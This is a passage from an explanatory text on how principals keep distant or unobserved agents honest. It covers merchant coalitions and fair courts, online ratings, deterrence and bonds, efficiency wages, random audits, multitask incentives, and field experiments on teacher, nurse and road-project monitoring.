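Greif replies that the word translated as "court" in Abūn's letter is *majlis*, which could mean any place where people gathered, and that the litigation over Khallūf's accounts came twelve years after the pepper sale. He says the works cited by Edwards and Ogilvie contain only four disputes about agents in Jewish courts, and none in Muslim courts. In an earlier rebuttal, *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders*, he said their examples of court use come mainly from the compulsory settlement of dead traders' estates. Greif accepts that the Maghribis went to court, but thinks courts mostly supported the reputation system by registering agreements, clearing up debts and making misconduct public.

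One dispute from around 1040 shows how the two could work together. A merchant in Fustat, Ya‘qūb ben Ibrahīm, appealed to a court several times against his agent in Tunisia, Yaḥyā ben Mūsā, without getting his money. He then threatened to denounce Yaḥyā to Jewish communities "in east and west". When a legal document about the affair reached Tunisia, people there turned hostile to Yaḥyā, and those who owed him money held it back. (Edwards and Ogilvie think that the hostility arose from a separate debt.)

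Greif also compares the Maghribis with the merchants of Genoa, who in his view relied more on the law and on one-to-one reputation. About 2% of the agents in his Maghribi sample were Muslims, while the Genoese sent at least 18% of their overseas investment through people from outside Genoa between 1155 and 1164. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first is a share of agents, defined by faith, and the second is a share of money, defined by where the people entrusted with it came from. His figures for traders who worked as both merchants and agents are more directly comparable, at 71% of the regular Maghribi traders and 21% in Genoa. A merchant who also serves as an agent has capital that others can withhold, as Yaḥyā found.

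The letters are good evidence that people outside a dispute sometimes punished an agent, but a weak basis for estimating how often the traders relied on the law instead, because papers left in a synagogue may not be a fair sample of their dealings with Muslim courts. The safest conclusion seems to be Goldberg's, that the traders used both gossip and legal mechanisms to manage distant agents.

Even if Greif is right, the coalition could not have grown indefinitely. The two leading merchants of the century had over 550 associates between them, so the group probably numbered in the hundreds or low thousands. Outsiders could expect little future work from its members and so had less to lose by cheating them. Greif notes that the Maghribis considered trade with the Christian world highly profitable but did not use Italian Jewish traders as agents, so the system that made insiders reliable also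 meant giving up business with outsiders.

### A judge who cannot make anyone pay

Milgrom and colleagues consider traders who belong to no such group. The Champagne fairs in France, the centre of European trade in the late twelfth and early thirteenth centuries, inspired their model. They assume the hardest case, in which no two traders meet twice and nobody sees anyone else's dealings. If both traders are honest, each earns 1. A trader who cheats an honest partner earns more than 1, and the partner makes a loss. If both cheat, both get nothing. Everyone cheats here, because no future partner can find out.

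The authors then add a judge, who keeps records but has no power to make anyone pay. Each round has six steps:

1. Each trader may pay the judge a fee to learn whether the partner has any unpaid judgments.
2. The two traders deal with each other, honestly or not.
3. Either may pay to bring a complaint, but only if they paid for the enquiry in step 1.
4. The judge investigates and awards damages to an honest trader whose partner cheated.
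5. The cheat pays the damages or refuses.
6. The judge records any refusal permanently.

Traders deal honestly if both have made the enquiry and neither has an unpaid judgment. Otherwise they refuse to deal. (In the model, both "cheat" and get nothing, which comes to the same thing.)

The system works only if everyone gains by doing their part. In the article's most demanding numerical example, cheating an honest partner earns 7 instead of 1. An enquiry costs 1/3, a complaint costs 3, and the victim receives only half of what a cheat pays. Each round's earnings count for 0.9 as much as those of the round before. A trader in good standing earns 2/3 per round after the enquiry fee, so future trade is worth 2/3 × 9 = 6. Suppose the damages cost the cheat 6, so the victim receives 3.

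| Decision | What complying costs | What not complying costs |
|---|---|---|
| Enquire about a partner | The fee of 1/3 | A deal worth 1, because the partner will refuse |
| Deal honestly | The extra 6 from cheating | Damages of 6 |
| Complain after being cheated | 3 | The 3 that the victim would receive |
| Pay the damages | 6 | Future trade worth 6 |
| Turn away a partner with an unpaid judgment | Nothing | A loss, because the partner would cheat |

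Three of these decisions balance exactly, so this example is at the limit of what the judge can achieve. If the costs or the temptation were lower, or trade more frequent, the judge could set damages that left everyone clearly better off complying. In general, let *Q* be the enquiry fee, *C* the cost of a complaint, *a* the earnings from cheating an honest partner, and *d* the weight of next round's earnings. Write *f*(*x*) for what it costs a cheat to deliver *x* to the victim. Damages of *J* work if

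(1 − *Q*)*d*/(1 − *d*) ≥ *f*(*J*) ≥ the larger of *a* − 1 and *f*(*C*).

Damages must be large enough to deter cheating and to make complaining worthwhile. They must not exceed the value of future trade, or the cheat will give up that trade rather than pay. A state that can seize property or imprison people can impose penalties above this limit, which is useful when few offences are discovered.

When a trader checks a partner's record, most of the benefit goes to other traders, because cheats lose business only if people check. Only the partner would notice if a trader didn't check. The judge gives traders a private reason to do so by refusing to hear complaints from those who haven't. The judge tells them only whether the partner has an unpaid judgment, so nobody needs to trace the partner's earlier dealings.

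When the system works, nobody cheats, so nobody pays for complaints or damages. But every trader pays for an enquiry in every round, and Milgrom and colleagues use this cost to explain why states eventually took over enforcement. If officials can seize a cheat's property, traders don't have to check on one another, and the saving grows with the volume of trade. On this view, states made it cheaper to enforce contracts that merchants could already enforce for themselves.

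Historians have challenged the example. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, find that public institutions enforced contracts at the fairs. In a column reposted by Naked Capitalism (2015), Ogilvie writes that the fairs had a dedicated public court and no private judges. Almendares (2025), in *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, also mentions research questioning whether the law merchant, the body of commercial custom that the judges supposedly applied, existed as a legal code.

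Milgrom and colleagues had allowed for some of this. They say a judge might be a local official, and that the fairs kept out merchants not in good standing and locked up those caught cheating. The incentives in the table are the same whether a prince or a guild employs the judge, as long as the judge is honest. But the fairs are a bad example of merchants managing without public authority.

The model also covers only one trading centre. A merchant who cheated at a small rival fair could return to Champagne, where the judge had no record of the offence.

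### Seller ratings

An online marketplace can keep one record of ratings for millions of traders, so even someone who sells postcards from home can earn a reputation. In 2004 Hardin doubted that trust could do much on the internet, where the parties often don't know each other, don't expect to meet again and can disappear at any moment. He thought that only a lasting business such as Amazon had enough dealings to earn a reputation.

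In *The Value of Reputation on eBay*, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) measured what such a reputation is worth. A highly rated seller offered matched batches of vintage postcards on eBay, some under his usual name and some under new names. Buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more when he used his established name. In a second experiment, one or two bad ratings made no difference to what buyers would pay a new seller.

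A dishonest seller who abandons an old account and opens another gives up roughly that premium on each sale. The premium on a $100 sale is about $8, so the seller would have to make thirteen such sales before the loss exceeded the gain from a single $100 theft. This estimate is rough because the experiment followed one seller of one kind of goods, and because a marketplace can also try to stop people from opening new accounts.

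Sellers can also corrupt the record. In *The Market for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022) studied Amazon sellers who recruited reviewers through private Facebook groups. They found that products' average ratings rose briefly while sellers were buying reviews, and that manipulating ratings substantially increased sales. After the sellers stopped, ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, especially for newer products. The researchers infer that most of the products were of low quality and that the fake reviews had misled customers. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission adopted a rule that prohibits buying and selling fake reviews and allows the agency to seek civil penalties for knowing violations.

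## How can a sanction bind an agent who is seldom observed?

Ratings, boycotts and courts can punish only misconduct that somebody discovers, and most of what agents do goes unseen. The threat of punishment can still keep agents honest if the penalty is large enough to offset the chance of escaping it. But agents may be unable to pay a large penalty, and *overseers* (auditors, inspectors and others whose job is to check agents) sometimes punish the wrong person.

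### The deterrence condition

Suppose the clerk who handles Ann's deposits has a chance to take £100 from the till. The *detection probability*, which is the chance that the bank discovers the theft and can prove it, is 5%. A sanction of £1,000 would cost a thief £50 on average, so a clerk who cares only about money would steal. At £2,000 the average cost is £100, and theft no longer pays. In general, a sanction *S* deters a theft worth *G* if

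*pS* ≥ *G*,

where *p* is the detection probability. *S* covers everything the clerk loses when the bank catches him. If the bank recovers the stolen £100, the other penalties need to add up to only £1,900.

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1968) gives the general version, in which people commit an offence if they expect more from it than from other uses of their time. An offender's expected utility is *pU*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*U*(*Y*), where *p* is the probability of being punished, *Y* is the income from the offence, *f* is the punishment expressed in money, and *U* is the value the offender puts on each level of income. For someone who values every pound equally, this comes to *Y* − *pf*, so the offence brings no expected gain once *pf* reaches *Y*.

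A 5% chance of losing £2,000 deters a person who is indifferent to risk as much as a 50% chance of losing £200. Someone who dislikes risk finds the first threat worse, and someone who enjoys risk finds the second worse. Becker notes that judges commonly believe certain punishment deters more than severe punishment. In his model, that can be true only if offenders like risk, and he cites estimates for seven serious crimes in the United States that point the same way. A simpler explanation is that many offenders have only a vague idea of the penalty, whereas the model assumes they know both its size and their chance of incurring it.

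Becker also explains why rare checks with heavy fines are tempting. Catching offenders takes police and court time, whereas a fine only moves money from one person to another. If the bank handles 1,000 transactions and each check costs £10, checking 5% of them costs £500. Checking 1% costs £100 and deters theft just as well if the sanction rises to £10,000. By the same reasoning, the bank should check almost no one and set a sanction large enough to ruin a thief.

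### Agents who cannot pay

Polinsky and Shavell (2005) point out in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* that a fine can't exceed the offender's wealth. If the clerk owns only £800, a fine of £2,000 deters no more than a fine of £800. With a 5% chance of detection, the expected fine is £40, which deters only thefts of £40 or less. To deter a theft of £100, the bank must catch the clerk 12.5% of the time, which takes two and a half times as much checking.

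Prison can punish people who have no money. But longer sentences cost the public more for guards and buildings, and they do more harm to the prisoner without compensating anyone. Polinsky and Shavell show that a threat of prison can avoid both problems in one case, when overseers always catch offenders and never punish anyone who met the required standard. A long enough sentence then deters everyone it is meant to deter, so nobody goes to prison.

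### Punishing honest agents by mistake

Real overseers make mistakes. A customer miscounts, a colleague enters the wrong figure, and an honest clerk can't explain the shortfall. Suppose the bank punishes honest clerks 1% of the time. Stealing then raises the chance of punishment only from 1% to 5%, so the deterrence condition becomes

(*p* − *m*)*S* ≥ *G*,

where *m* is the rate of mistaken punishment. The sanction has to rise from £2,000 to £2,500, since 4% of £2,500 is £100. An honest clerk now expects to lose £25, and the bank will probably have to pay clerks more to make them accept that risk.

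The cost increases quickly as the two rates get closer. If the bank punished honest clerks 4% of the time, the sanction would have to be £10,000, and each honest clerk would expect to lose £400. If it punished honest and dishonest clerks equally often, no sanction would deter anyone. Evidence that helps the bank punish fewer honest clerks is therefore worth paying for, even if the bank catches no more thieves.

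Wrongful punishments can also outnumber deserved ones. If each of 1,000 clerks has one opportunity a year to steal and 10 of them take it, a 5% chance of detection means the bank catches about one thief every two years. In the same two years it punishes about 20 honest clerks. If the sanction deterred every theft, everyone the bank punished would be innocent. In a later lecture, Becker said the state should consider the likelihood of punishing innocent people when it sets penalties.

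### Bonds and pensions

Principals can also give agents something to lose. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, were concerned with police officers and other officials who might take bribes. Olken (2017), in *Corruption Lecture*, sets out a simple version of their model. An official earns *w* and could earn *v* elsewhere. Someone offers the official a bribe of *G*. With probability *p* the state discovers this, and the official ends up with only *v*. Otherwise the official keeps both the wage and the bribe. Refusing is at least as good as accepting if

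*w* ≥ *pv* + (1 − *p*)(*w* + *G*), which means *w* − *v* ≥ *G*(1 − *p*)/*p*.

To deter a £100 bribe when the chance of detection is 12.5%, the job must pay £700 more than the official could earn elsewhere. An official who accepts the bribe then risks losing both that £700 and the bribe, which together make up the £800 that the deterrence condition requires.

This premium makes the post worth more than is needed to attract applicants, so Becker and Stigler suggested selling the post. If the official pays £700 to take the job, the premium returns that payment, and the official earns no more overall than elsewhere. But a corrupt official who gets caught doesn't recover the £700, so the entry fee works as a *bond*, a sum that the agent forfeits for misconduct. A pension can also serve as a bond if the employer holds back part of the official's pay until retirement and cancels it on dismissal.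 Under an older British law described by FindLaw, an official convicted of corruption for a second time could lose pension rights.

In theory, a large enough bond would let the state stop checking almost entirely. At a detection probability of 1%, the bond would be £9,900. But Olken points out that high entry fees would encourage the state to dismiss officials without cause, so the best detection probability is above zero. Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, make the same objection to bonds in private firms. Outsiders usually can't observe how hard an employee worked, so an honest employee has to rely on the firm not to claim that they shirked and keep the bond. The firm can also cheat on pay that rises with seniority, by dismissing workers just before the higher pay begins.

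Shapiro and Stiglitz think an employer's reputation is only a partial remedy, because job applicants rarely know whether earlier dismissals were deserved. Sending forfeited bonds to a charity would remove the employer's reason to lie, but also some of its reward for catching real shirkers. Many workers also couldn't afford a bond, especially where shirking is hard to detect and the bond must therefore be large.

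Employers rarely ask for bonds. In *Do Deferred Wages Dominate Involuntary Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device?*, Akerlof and Katz (1986) mention that the airline TWA made the news by charging trainee flight attendants between $250 and $1,000 for their training. Some economists had argued that firms don't need explicit bonds because they can underpay workers early in their careers and overpay them later. Akerlof and Katz show why this is an imperfect substitute, even if firms are honest.

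They compare the unpaid wages to a trust fund that a worker loses on dismissal. Suppose the bank holds back £100 of the clerk's pay each year, and each year he has a chance to steal £100 with a 12.5% risk of being caught. If caught, he loses the fund and must return the stolen money. The fund is too small to deter him until it reaches £700, which takes seven years. In many versions of their model, the firm does better to pay new workers a premium than to tolerate their shirking. If the firm can vary how closely it checks, it should check new workers closely and ease off as their funds grow.

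### Wages that make a job worth keeping

Shapiro and Stiglitz consider workers who have posted no bond and whose employer can only dismiss them. Dismissal doesn't hurt a worker who can immediately find an equally good job, so the employer has to make the job worth keeping. In their model, a worker makes an effort instead of shirking if

*w* ≥ *rV* + (*r* + *b* + *q*)*e*/*q*.

The symbols have the following meanings:

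- *w* is the wage.
- *e* is the cost of effort to the worker, expressed in money.
- *q* is the rate at which the firm catches a shirking worker.
- *b* is the rate at which workers leave for unrelated reasons, such as moving to another town.
- *r* is the interest rate at which the worker discounts the future.
- *V* is the lifetime value of being unemployed now, including the value of any jobs the person later finds. *rV* is the steady income that would be worth as much.

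Suppose *rV* is £20,000 a year, effort costs the worker £2,000 a year, the interest rate is 5%, and workers leave at a rate of 15% a year. If the firm catches shirkers at a rate of 50% a year, the wage must be at least

£20,000 + (0.05 + 0.15 + 0.50) × £2,000/0.50 = £22,800.

Of the extra £2,800, £2,000 compensates the worker for the effort, and the other £800 makes dismissal a loss. If the firm catches shirkers at a rate of only 10% a year, the wage must be £26,000.

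This is a form of the deterrence condition in which the penalty is losing the job. At a wage of £22,800, a shirker's job is worth £4,000 more over time than unemployment, and a 50% yearly rate of losing that £4,000 just offsets the £2,000 saved by shirking. At the lower rate of detection, the job must be worth £20,000 more than unemployment. The wage must also be higher if workers leave often, because people who expect to leave soon lose less by being fired.

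A firm that pays more than others gives its workers something to lose. This threat weakens if every firm raises wages, because a dismissed worker can take another well-paid job. However, higher wages reduce how many workers firms want to hire, and the resulting unemployment makes dismissal a threat again. Shapiro and Stiglitz conclude that where firms can't monitor workers perfectly, full employment is impossible unless workers shirk. In their model, the unemployment that deters shirking harms workers who have never shirked and would gladly work for less.

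The result depends on dismissal carrying no stigma, which holds in the model because all workers are identical and employers know it. If future employers held a dismissal against a worker, lower unemployment might be enough to deter shirking. Shapiro and Stiglitz think their mechanism matters most in lower-paid manual work, where employment histories matter less to employers.

### Random audits

The deterrence condition depends on the probability of detection that the agent faces when deciding whether to cheat. If an auditor checks every twentieth transaction and the clerk knows which ones those are, the clerk is certain to be caught cheating on the twentieth and safe on the other nineteen. The bank is still checking 5% of transactions, but no sanction would deter cheating on the rest. If the auditor instead picks the same share of transactions at random, the clerk faces a 5% risk of detection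 on each one.

Randomness isn't enough if the clerk can tell when an audit is happening. The auditor may ask unusual questions, or the test deposit may come in suspiciously new banknotes. Suppose the clerk recognises half of all audits and never mistakes an ordinary transaction for one. Of 1,000 transactions, 50 are audits, and the clerk recognises 25 of them. The other 975 transactions look ordinary, but 25 of these are audits, so the chance of an audit when everything looks ordinary is 25/975, or about 2.6%. If an audit always exposes a theft, the sanctions needed to deter a £100 theft are as follows.

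| Share of audits the clerk recognises | Chance of an audit when nothing looks unusual | Sanction needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | £2,000 |
| Half | 2.6% | £3,900 |
| Nine in ten | 0.5% | £19,100 |
| All | 0% | No sanction is enough |

If the clerk owns only £800 and recognises half of the audits, the bank would have to audit about 22% of transactions instead of 12.5%. The audit results would also be misleading, because a clerk who behaves well whenever he recognises an audit will have a good record even if he steals at other times.

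Overseers can disguise a check as ordinary business, as a shop does when it sends someone posing as a customer. They can also wait until a clerk has completed his transactions before choosing which to examine. The clerk then can't know at the time which ones will be checked, but this second method works only if he can't alter the records before the auditor arrives.

### Paying by results

Sometimes nobody can observe the agent's effort, but the principal can see the result. Suppose a sales agent wins a contract 80% of the time with careful preparation and 50% of the time without it. Preparing takes time and effort that the agent values at £30. Because preparation raises the chance of winning by 30 percentage points, a bonus for winning must be at least £100 to make it worthwhile.

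Withholding the bonus is a sanction with a high rate of mistakes. Careless agents miss the £100 bonus 50% of the time, and careful ones miss it 20% of the time. Not preparing therefore reduces an agent's expected bonus by (0.50 − 0.20) × £100 = £30, which equals the amount the agent would save. If preparation raised the chance of winning only from 50% to 55%, the bonus would have to be £600 to offset that saving, and a careful agent would miss it 45% of the time.

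Most agents dislike having their pay depend so much on luck. According to Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber (2007), in *Agency Revisited*, the standard economic model therefore generally recommends a fixed payment plus some reward for performance. A larger reward gives the agent more reason to work but also more risk, and the principal has to pay for that risk. A smaller one saves money but leaves some shirking. (Rewards for measured results can also draw effort away from everything else the principal wants.)

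In 1979 the economist Bengt Holmström worked out which signals besides the result a principal should use in setting an agent's pay. A signal is worth using if it gives the principal information about the agent's effort that the result alone does not, even if the agent has no control over the signal.

For example, suppose the sales agent, when prepared, fails only in market slumps, which happen 20% of the time and make every sale impossible. The principal can detect a slump from other agents' sales. If she withholds the £100 bonus only when the agent fails in a normal market, a careful agent always gets it and no longer bears any risk. A careless agent misses it 30% of the time, which still gives the agent just enough reason to prepare. Making the bonus also depend on a coin toss would only add risk, because the toss gives no information about whether the agent prepared.

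### Legal duties

Many agents receive a fixed fee and still do careful work. Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber attribute much of this to the law, which in many cases treats an agent as a *fiduciary*, someone with a legal duty to act in the principal's interests. Such duties can exist without a detailed contract, or even without pay. A son who holds his mother's power of attorney may not give her property to himself without authority, even if the document granting the power includes nothing about his duties.

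In one model, the principal pays a fixed wage that covers the cost of reasonable care. If the result is good, nobody investigates. If it is bad, a court may be able to establish how much care the agent took, and if it was too little, the agent pays a penalty based on the principal's loss.

Suppose the sales agent owes such a duty, and a lost contract costs the principal £200. A careless agent loses the contract 50% of the time, and the court can establish what happened in half of those cases, so the chance of a penalty is 25%. The penalty must then be at least £120 to offset the £30 the agent saves by not preparing, and an order to compensate the principal for the full £200 is more than enough. If the court could establish the facts in only 10% of failures, the penalty would have to be at least £600, three times the loss. Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber mention that courts sometimes award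 such *punitive damages* to make up for imperfect detection.

A penalty has an advantage over a bonus because the court examines the agent's conduct before imposing it. A careful agent who loses the contract through bad luck pays nothing, so the principal doesn't have to compensate the agent for risk. The same reasoning applies to an agent who exaggerates how hard a task is to get better terms. If the agent has a duty to disclose the truth, the threat of a penalty can make honesty the better choice.

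They say that a principal who pays a fixed wage in this way trusts the agent, though by Hardin's definition she does not. The model also assumes that courts never punish a careful agent. In practice, a judge who knows that things turned out badly may be too quick to find carelessness, and agents will then spend effort protecting themselves. The duty is also a weak threat to an agent who can't pay damages, and it does nothing about losses that the principal never notices. Its main strength is that it covers situations nobody foresaw, as with the doctor and the herbal powder.

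### When checking costs more than it saves

A principal gains nothing by checking an agent who would have been honest anyway. *On the Reliability of Trusting* (James, 2001) models a principal who can either trust an agent or pay for monitoring. Monitoring changes the behaviour only of agents who moderately dislike breaking a promise, because those who strongly dislike it work properly even when unmonitored, and those who hardly mind may shirk even when monitored.

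Suppose shirking costs the principal £100, monitoring costs £20 per agent, and 90% of agents would work properly when monitored. If 60% would work properly unmonitored, monitoring prevents an average loss of £30 per agent and is worth its cost. If 85% would work properly unmonitored, it prevents an average loss of only £5 and is not worth its cost. This leaves aside what the principal saves or loses by dismissing the shirkers she catches, and assumes monitoring doesn't weaken agents' own wish to keep their promises. The principal usually doesn't know these percentages, but she can learn about a particular agent by checking closely at first.

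Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, model this approach by treating trust as monitoring someone less. Pairs of players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate, and a player must pay to find out what the other did. Mutual cooperation earns each player 1 per round, and in the main simulations a check costs 0.25 and a game lasts 50 rounds. The simulated population has 100 players, who tend to copy strategies that earn more.

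A player using *tit for tat* cooperates first and then copies the partner's previous move, which requires checking every round. A trusting player plays tit for tat for three rounds. If the partner has cooperated, the trusting player then cooperates while checking at random in a quarter of the remaining rounds, and returns permanently to tit for tat after discovering a defection. Over 50 rounds, two players who always check earn 37.5 each, while two trusting players earn about 46.3 each because they check less often.

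The model also includes an exploiting strategy, which cooperates until its partner relaxes and then always defects. A partner who checks a quarter of the time discovers the defection after about four rounds on average, and the exploiter then loses the benefits of cooperation for the rest of the game. If the partner checks only 4% of the time, the exploiter profits in about 21 of the remaining 47 rounds.

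Perret and colleagues found that in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, trusting was the most common strategy when checks were moderately expensive. Including the trusting and exploiting strategies increased cooperation in this game at every monitoring cost they studied, although players who always defected were most common when checks were very expensive. The increase in cooperation was smaller in games with less temptation to defect.

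Occasional checks also made cooperation more robust when players sometimes defected by mistake. Tit for tat answers every accidental defection with another, which can start a long series of retaliations, much like the collapse in Kandori's model of a community without records. A trusting player misses most accidents because they happen in rounds it doesn't check. Reducing the frequency of checks from 25% to 4% lowered cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma but raised it in the games with less temptation to defect.

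These results come from simulated players with fixed rules, and the frequency of checks can't evolve in the simulation. The only penalty is that the partner stops cooperating, so the model describes a relationship more than an institution. A bank that can add dismissal and prosecution to the loss of the relationship can check less often. By Perret and colleagues' measure, it would then trust its clerks more, even if its opinion of them hadn't improved and it had only increased the penalty for theft.

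## Where has outside monitoring worked, and what has it missed?

In the models so far, the agent has had one task, and an overseer could sometimes find out whether the agent had done it. Most jobs involve several tasks, and some are much easier to check than others. A bank can count the cash in a clerk's till, but it can't easily tell whether he explained a loan honestly to a customer. Rewards and penalties for how he handles cash may change how he explains loans.

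### Rewarding only what can be measured

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill pupils in the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and written and spoken communication. Both sides could be right, so a school needs to know how much the drilling displaces other teaching.

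Suppose the school can measure basic skills exactly but can't measure thinking skills at all. The best reward for each extra hour's worth of basic skills is then

*B*₁ − *kB*₂,

where *B*₁ is what another hour spent on basic skills is worth to the school, *B*₂ is what another hour spent on thinking skills is worth, and *k* is how many hours the teacher takes away from thinking skills for each hour added to basic skills. If the tests are unreliable and the teacher dislikes risk, the best reward is closer to zero.

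If *B*₁ is £20 and *B*₂ is £30, the results are as follows.

| Effect of an extra hour of basic skills on the time spent on thinking skills | Best reward per hour |
|---|---|
| Adds 12 minutes | £26 |
| None | £20 |
| Takes away 30 minutes | £5 |
| Takes away 40 minutes | Nothing |
| Takes away 60 minutes | A penalty of £10 |

In the last case, the school loses more than it gains from good test results. Penalizing good results wouldn't help, because a teacher could avoid the penalty by letting the results fall, so the school would do best to pay a fixed salary. In the first case, the two kinds of teaching support each other, so the school should pay more for test results than they are worth in themselves.

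Fixed pay is also best if the principal can't do without the unmeasured task. Suppose Ann hires a builder to renovate her kitchen. For a flat fee, he is willing to work 40 hours a week, and he doesn't mind how he divides them between careful work and fast progress. The value of a week's work to Ann is £5 times the hours he spends on care times the hours he spends on speed. If he spends 20 hours on each, as she wishes, the week is worth £2,000.

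Now Ann offers a bonus for finishing early. An hour of careful work earns the builder nothing extra, so he spends all his time on speed. Even if the bonus persuades him to work 50 hours, the week is worth £5 × 0 × 50, which is nothing. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this argument to explain why contracts for home renovation rarely reward timely completion, although delays are common and very disruptive. Such clauses are common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and check quality. (Homeowners also change their minds about the design more often, which would make a deadline hard to enforce.)

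Fast-food chains offer a similar contrast. At the time of the article, McDonald's and Burger King franchisees kept at least 90% of their restaurants' sales revenue, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit reward for sales or profit. A franchisee who neglects the restaurant reduces the value of their own business, whereas a manager paid by sales could let the company's restaurant run down. This pattern fits the theory, but a better test is to change people's incentives and see what happens to the work nobody measures.

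### Cameras in village schools

*Incentives Work* (Duflo, Hanna and Ryan 2011) reports such a test in the Udaipur district of Rajasthan, India. The charity Seva Mandir ran small village schools there with one teacher each, so a school closed whenever its teacher stayed away. Before the experiment, teachers were absent 44% of the time, even though Seva Mandir had tried scolding them and threatening to dismiss them.

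In September 2003 the charity Seva Mandir gave cameras to the teachers at 57 randomly chosen schools. A pupil photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day, and the camera stamped each picture with a date and time that the teacher couldn't alter. A day counted if the two photographs were at least five hours apart and both showed at least eight children. A teacher earned 500 rupees for attending up to ten days a month and 50 rupees for each further day. In 56 comparison schools, teachers received a flat 1,000 rupees. They could in theory lose their jobs for repeated absence, but the charity dismissed nobody during the study.

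The researchers measured attendance through unannounced visits to both groups of schools. Over 30 months, teachers were absent 21% of the time in the camera schools and 42% in the comparison schools. The payments seem to have mattered more than the cameras. When the researchers removed the payments from their statistical model of the camera schools, the model predicted the attendance they had observed in the comparison schools.

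The teachers don't seem to have made up for coming more often by teaching less. When visitors found a school open, teachers in the camera and comparison schools were equally likely to be in the classroom, using the blackboard and talking to pupils. These are crude measures, since a teacher can talk to a class without teaching it much. The test results are more convincing. After a year, pupils in the camera schools had received about 30% more days of teaching and scored 0.17 standard deviations higher than pupils in the comparison schools.

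Duflo and colleagues think that teaching took little extra effort once the teachers were at school. Lessons followed a fixed routine, and one teacher said he planned the day's activities while walking to work. In terms of the table above, attendance and teaching supported each other. The same scheme might work less well for a job that needs hours of preparation at home, which a camera at the school can't record.

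The teachers mostly accepted the principle of the scheme, but some complained about rigid rules, such as not counting a day of four hours and 55 minutes. Others said that neighbours had stopped asking them to do other jobs during school hours, because everyone knew that an absent teacher would lose pay.

### Time clocks for nurses

Seva Mandir tried a similar approach with government nurses in the same district, but it failed (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse*, 2008). A survey in 2002 and 2003 had found the smallest government health centres closed 56% of the time. In the main experiment, the charity monitored nurses on Mondays at 33 randomly chosen single-nurse centres, with 39 similar centres as the comparison group. Each monitored nurse had to stamp a register three times a day with a machine that recorded the date and time.

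The district's health administration set the penalties. A nurse could miss up to half of the monitored days in a month without losing pay. A nurse who missed more would lose pay for each absence, and one who did so again in a second month would be suspended.

From May to October 2006, the first six months of the evaluation, monitored nurses were present on 59% of Mondays, against 30% in the comparison centres. They also came more often than the comparison nurses on days when nobody was checking, so they weren't just moving their absences to the rest of the week. From November to the following June, nurses in both groups were present on 43% of Mondays.

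The official records hid this decline. As nurses came less often, the records showed more "exempt days", on which a nurse was supposedly working elsewhere, and more days with a broken machine. Some machines looked as if someone had thrown them at a wall. A nurse with a broken machine didn't have to stamp the register until she met a monitor to get it replaced, so she had an incentive to stay away. Only her supervisors at a larger health centre could confirm an exempt day, and they refused to show the researchers their lists. The extra exempt days were for fieldwork such as surveys and immunisation, which nobody could check, while the number of official meetings had not risen.

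Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the health administration undermined its own penalties. Its officials faced pressure from the nurses, and exempting them was less embarrassing than cancelling the scheme. The machines still recorded absences, but the administration no longer penalized nurses for them.

The same charity measured much the same conduct in both schemes, but it paid the teachers itself, whereas the nurses' pay depended on officials who had reasons to let them off. This is probably the main reason the results differed. Government nurses were also in a stronger position to resist than teachers on short contracts, which may also have contributed.

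Better attendance also did less for patients than for pupils. Even in the first six months, the number of patients at an open centre didn't rise. Many villagers may have given up on public health care or needed longer to notice the improvement. Some told the researchers they suspected the nurses were interested only in sterilising them.

### Audited roads in Indonesia

In the Indonesian study, overseers were looking for theft. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 villages on Java that were each about to build a gravel road with a public grant, typically about $8,800. Each project normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. Olken arranged for officials in 283 randomly chosen villages to hear before construction began that auditors would certainly come. The auditors would read their findings aloud at an open village meeting.

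To measure theft, engineers dug samples from each finished road and estimated how much rock, sand and gravel it contained. They asked local suppliers about prices and villagers about wages, then compared their estimate of the road's cost with what the village had reported. They also built test roads to learn how much material is lost through ordinary waste.

In villages without the threat of a certain audit, about 28% of the reported spending was missing. The threat reduced this by about eight percentage points, or roughly $700 on a typical grant. Missing spending fell as much in villages that auditors visited only after construction as in those they also visited during it, so officials seem to have responded to the threat itself. The savings came from officials exaggerating the quantities of materials and labour less. They hadn't exaggerated prices to begin with, presumably because anyone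 can look them up.

The auditors didn't check who got jobs on the road project. Relatives of village officials became about eight percentage points more likely to work on the road for pay, and relatives of the project's head about 14 points more likely. These are large increases, since around 30% of households in the survey had someone working on the road. Officials who could no longer take as much gravel money may have helped their families instead.

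Olken found some evidence against a kinder explanation, that officials facing an audit wanted a better road and thought their relatives would work harder. Officials looking for reliable workers should also have hired more people with many social ties in the village, but they didn't. Relatives were also more likely to get the better-paid skilled jobs. He considers the evidence suggestive but not conclusive, and it doesn't show whether the jobs cost the village as much as the thefts they replaced.

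About 20% of the money still went missing in villages that were certain of an audit. An audit that is certain to happen can still be unlikely to detect theft. The auditors found some fault in 90% of villages, but most of the faults were procedural, such as missing receipts. Villages with worse paperwork did tend to have more money missing, but these faults were rarely enough to prosecute anyone. Audits had the largest effect where the village head faced an election within two years, and so had more to lose from an embarrassing report.

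Olken also tested whether villagers could do the monitoring. In some villages, his team handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings at which officials accounted for the money. The invitations raised attendance by about 40% and reduced missing wages, but the average amount missing overall didn't fall significantly. Workers had a strong reason to check their own pay, but each would have gained little by counting truckloads of gravel, because most of the benefit would have gone to others.

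### Income that someone else reports

Tax authorities can check wages and interest more cheaply than by audit, because employers and banks report what they pay. A taxpayer who understates either figure contradicts a document the authority already holds. Nobody files a similar report on the cash a plumber receives from customers.

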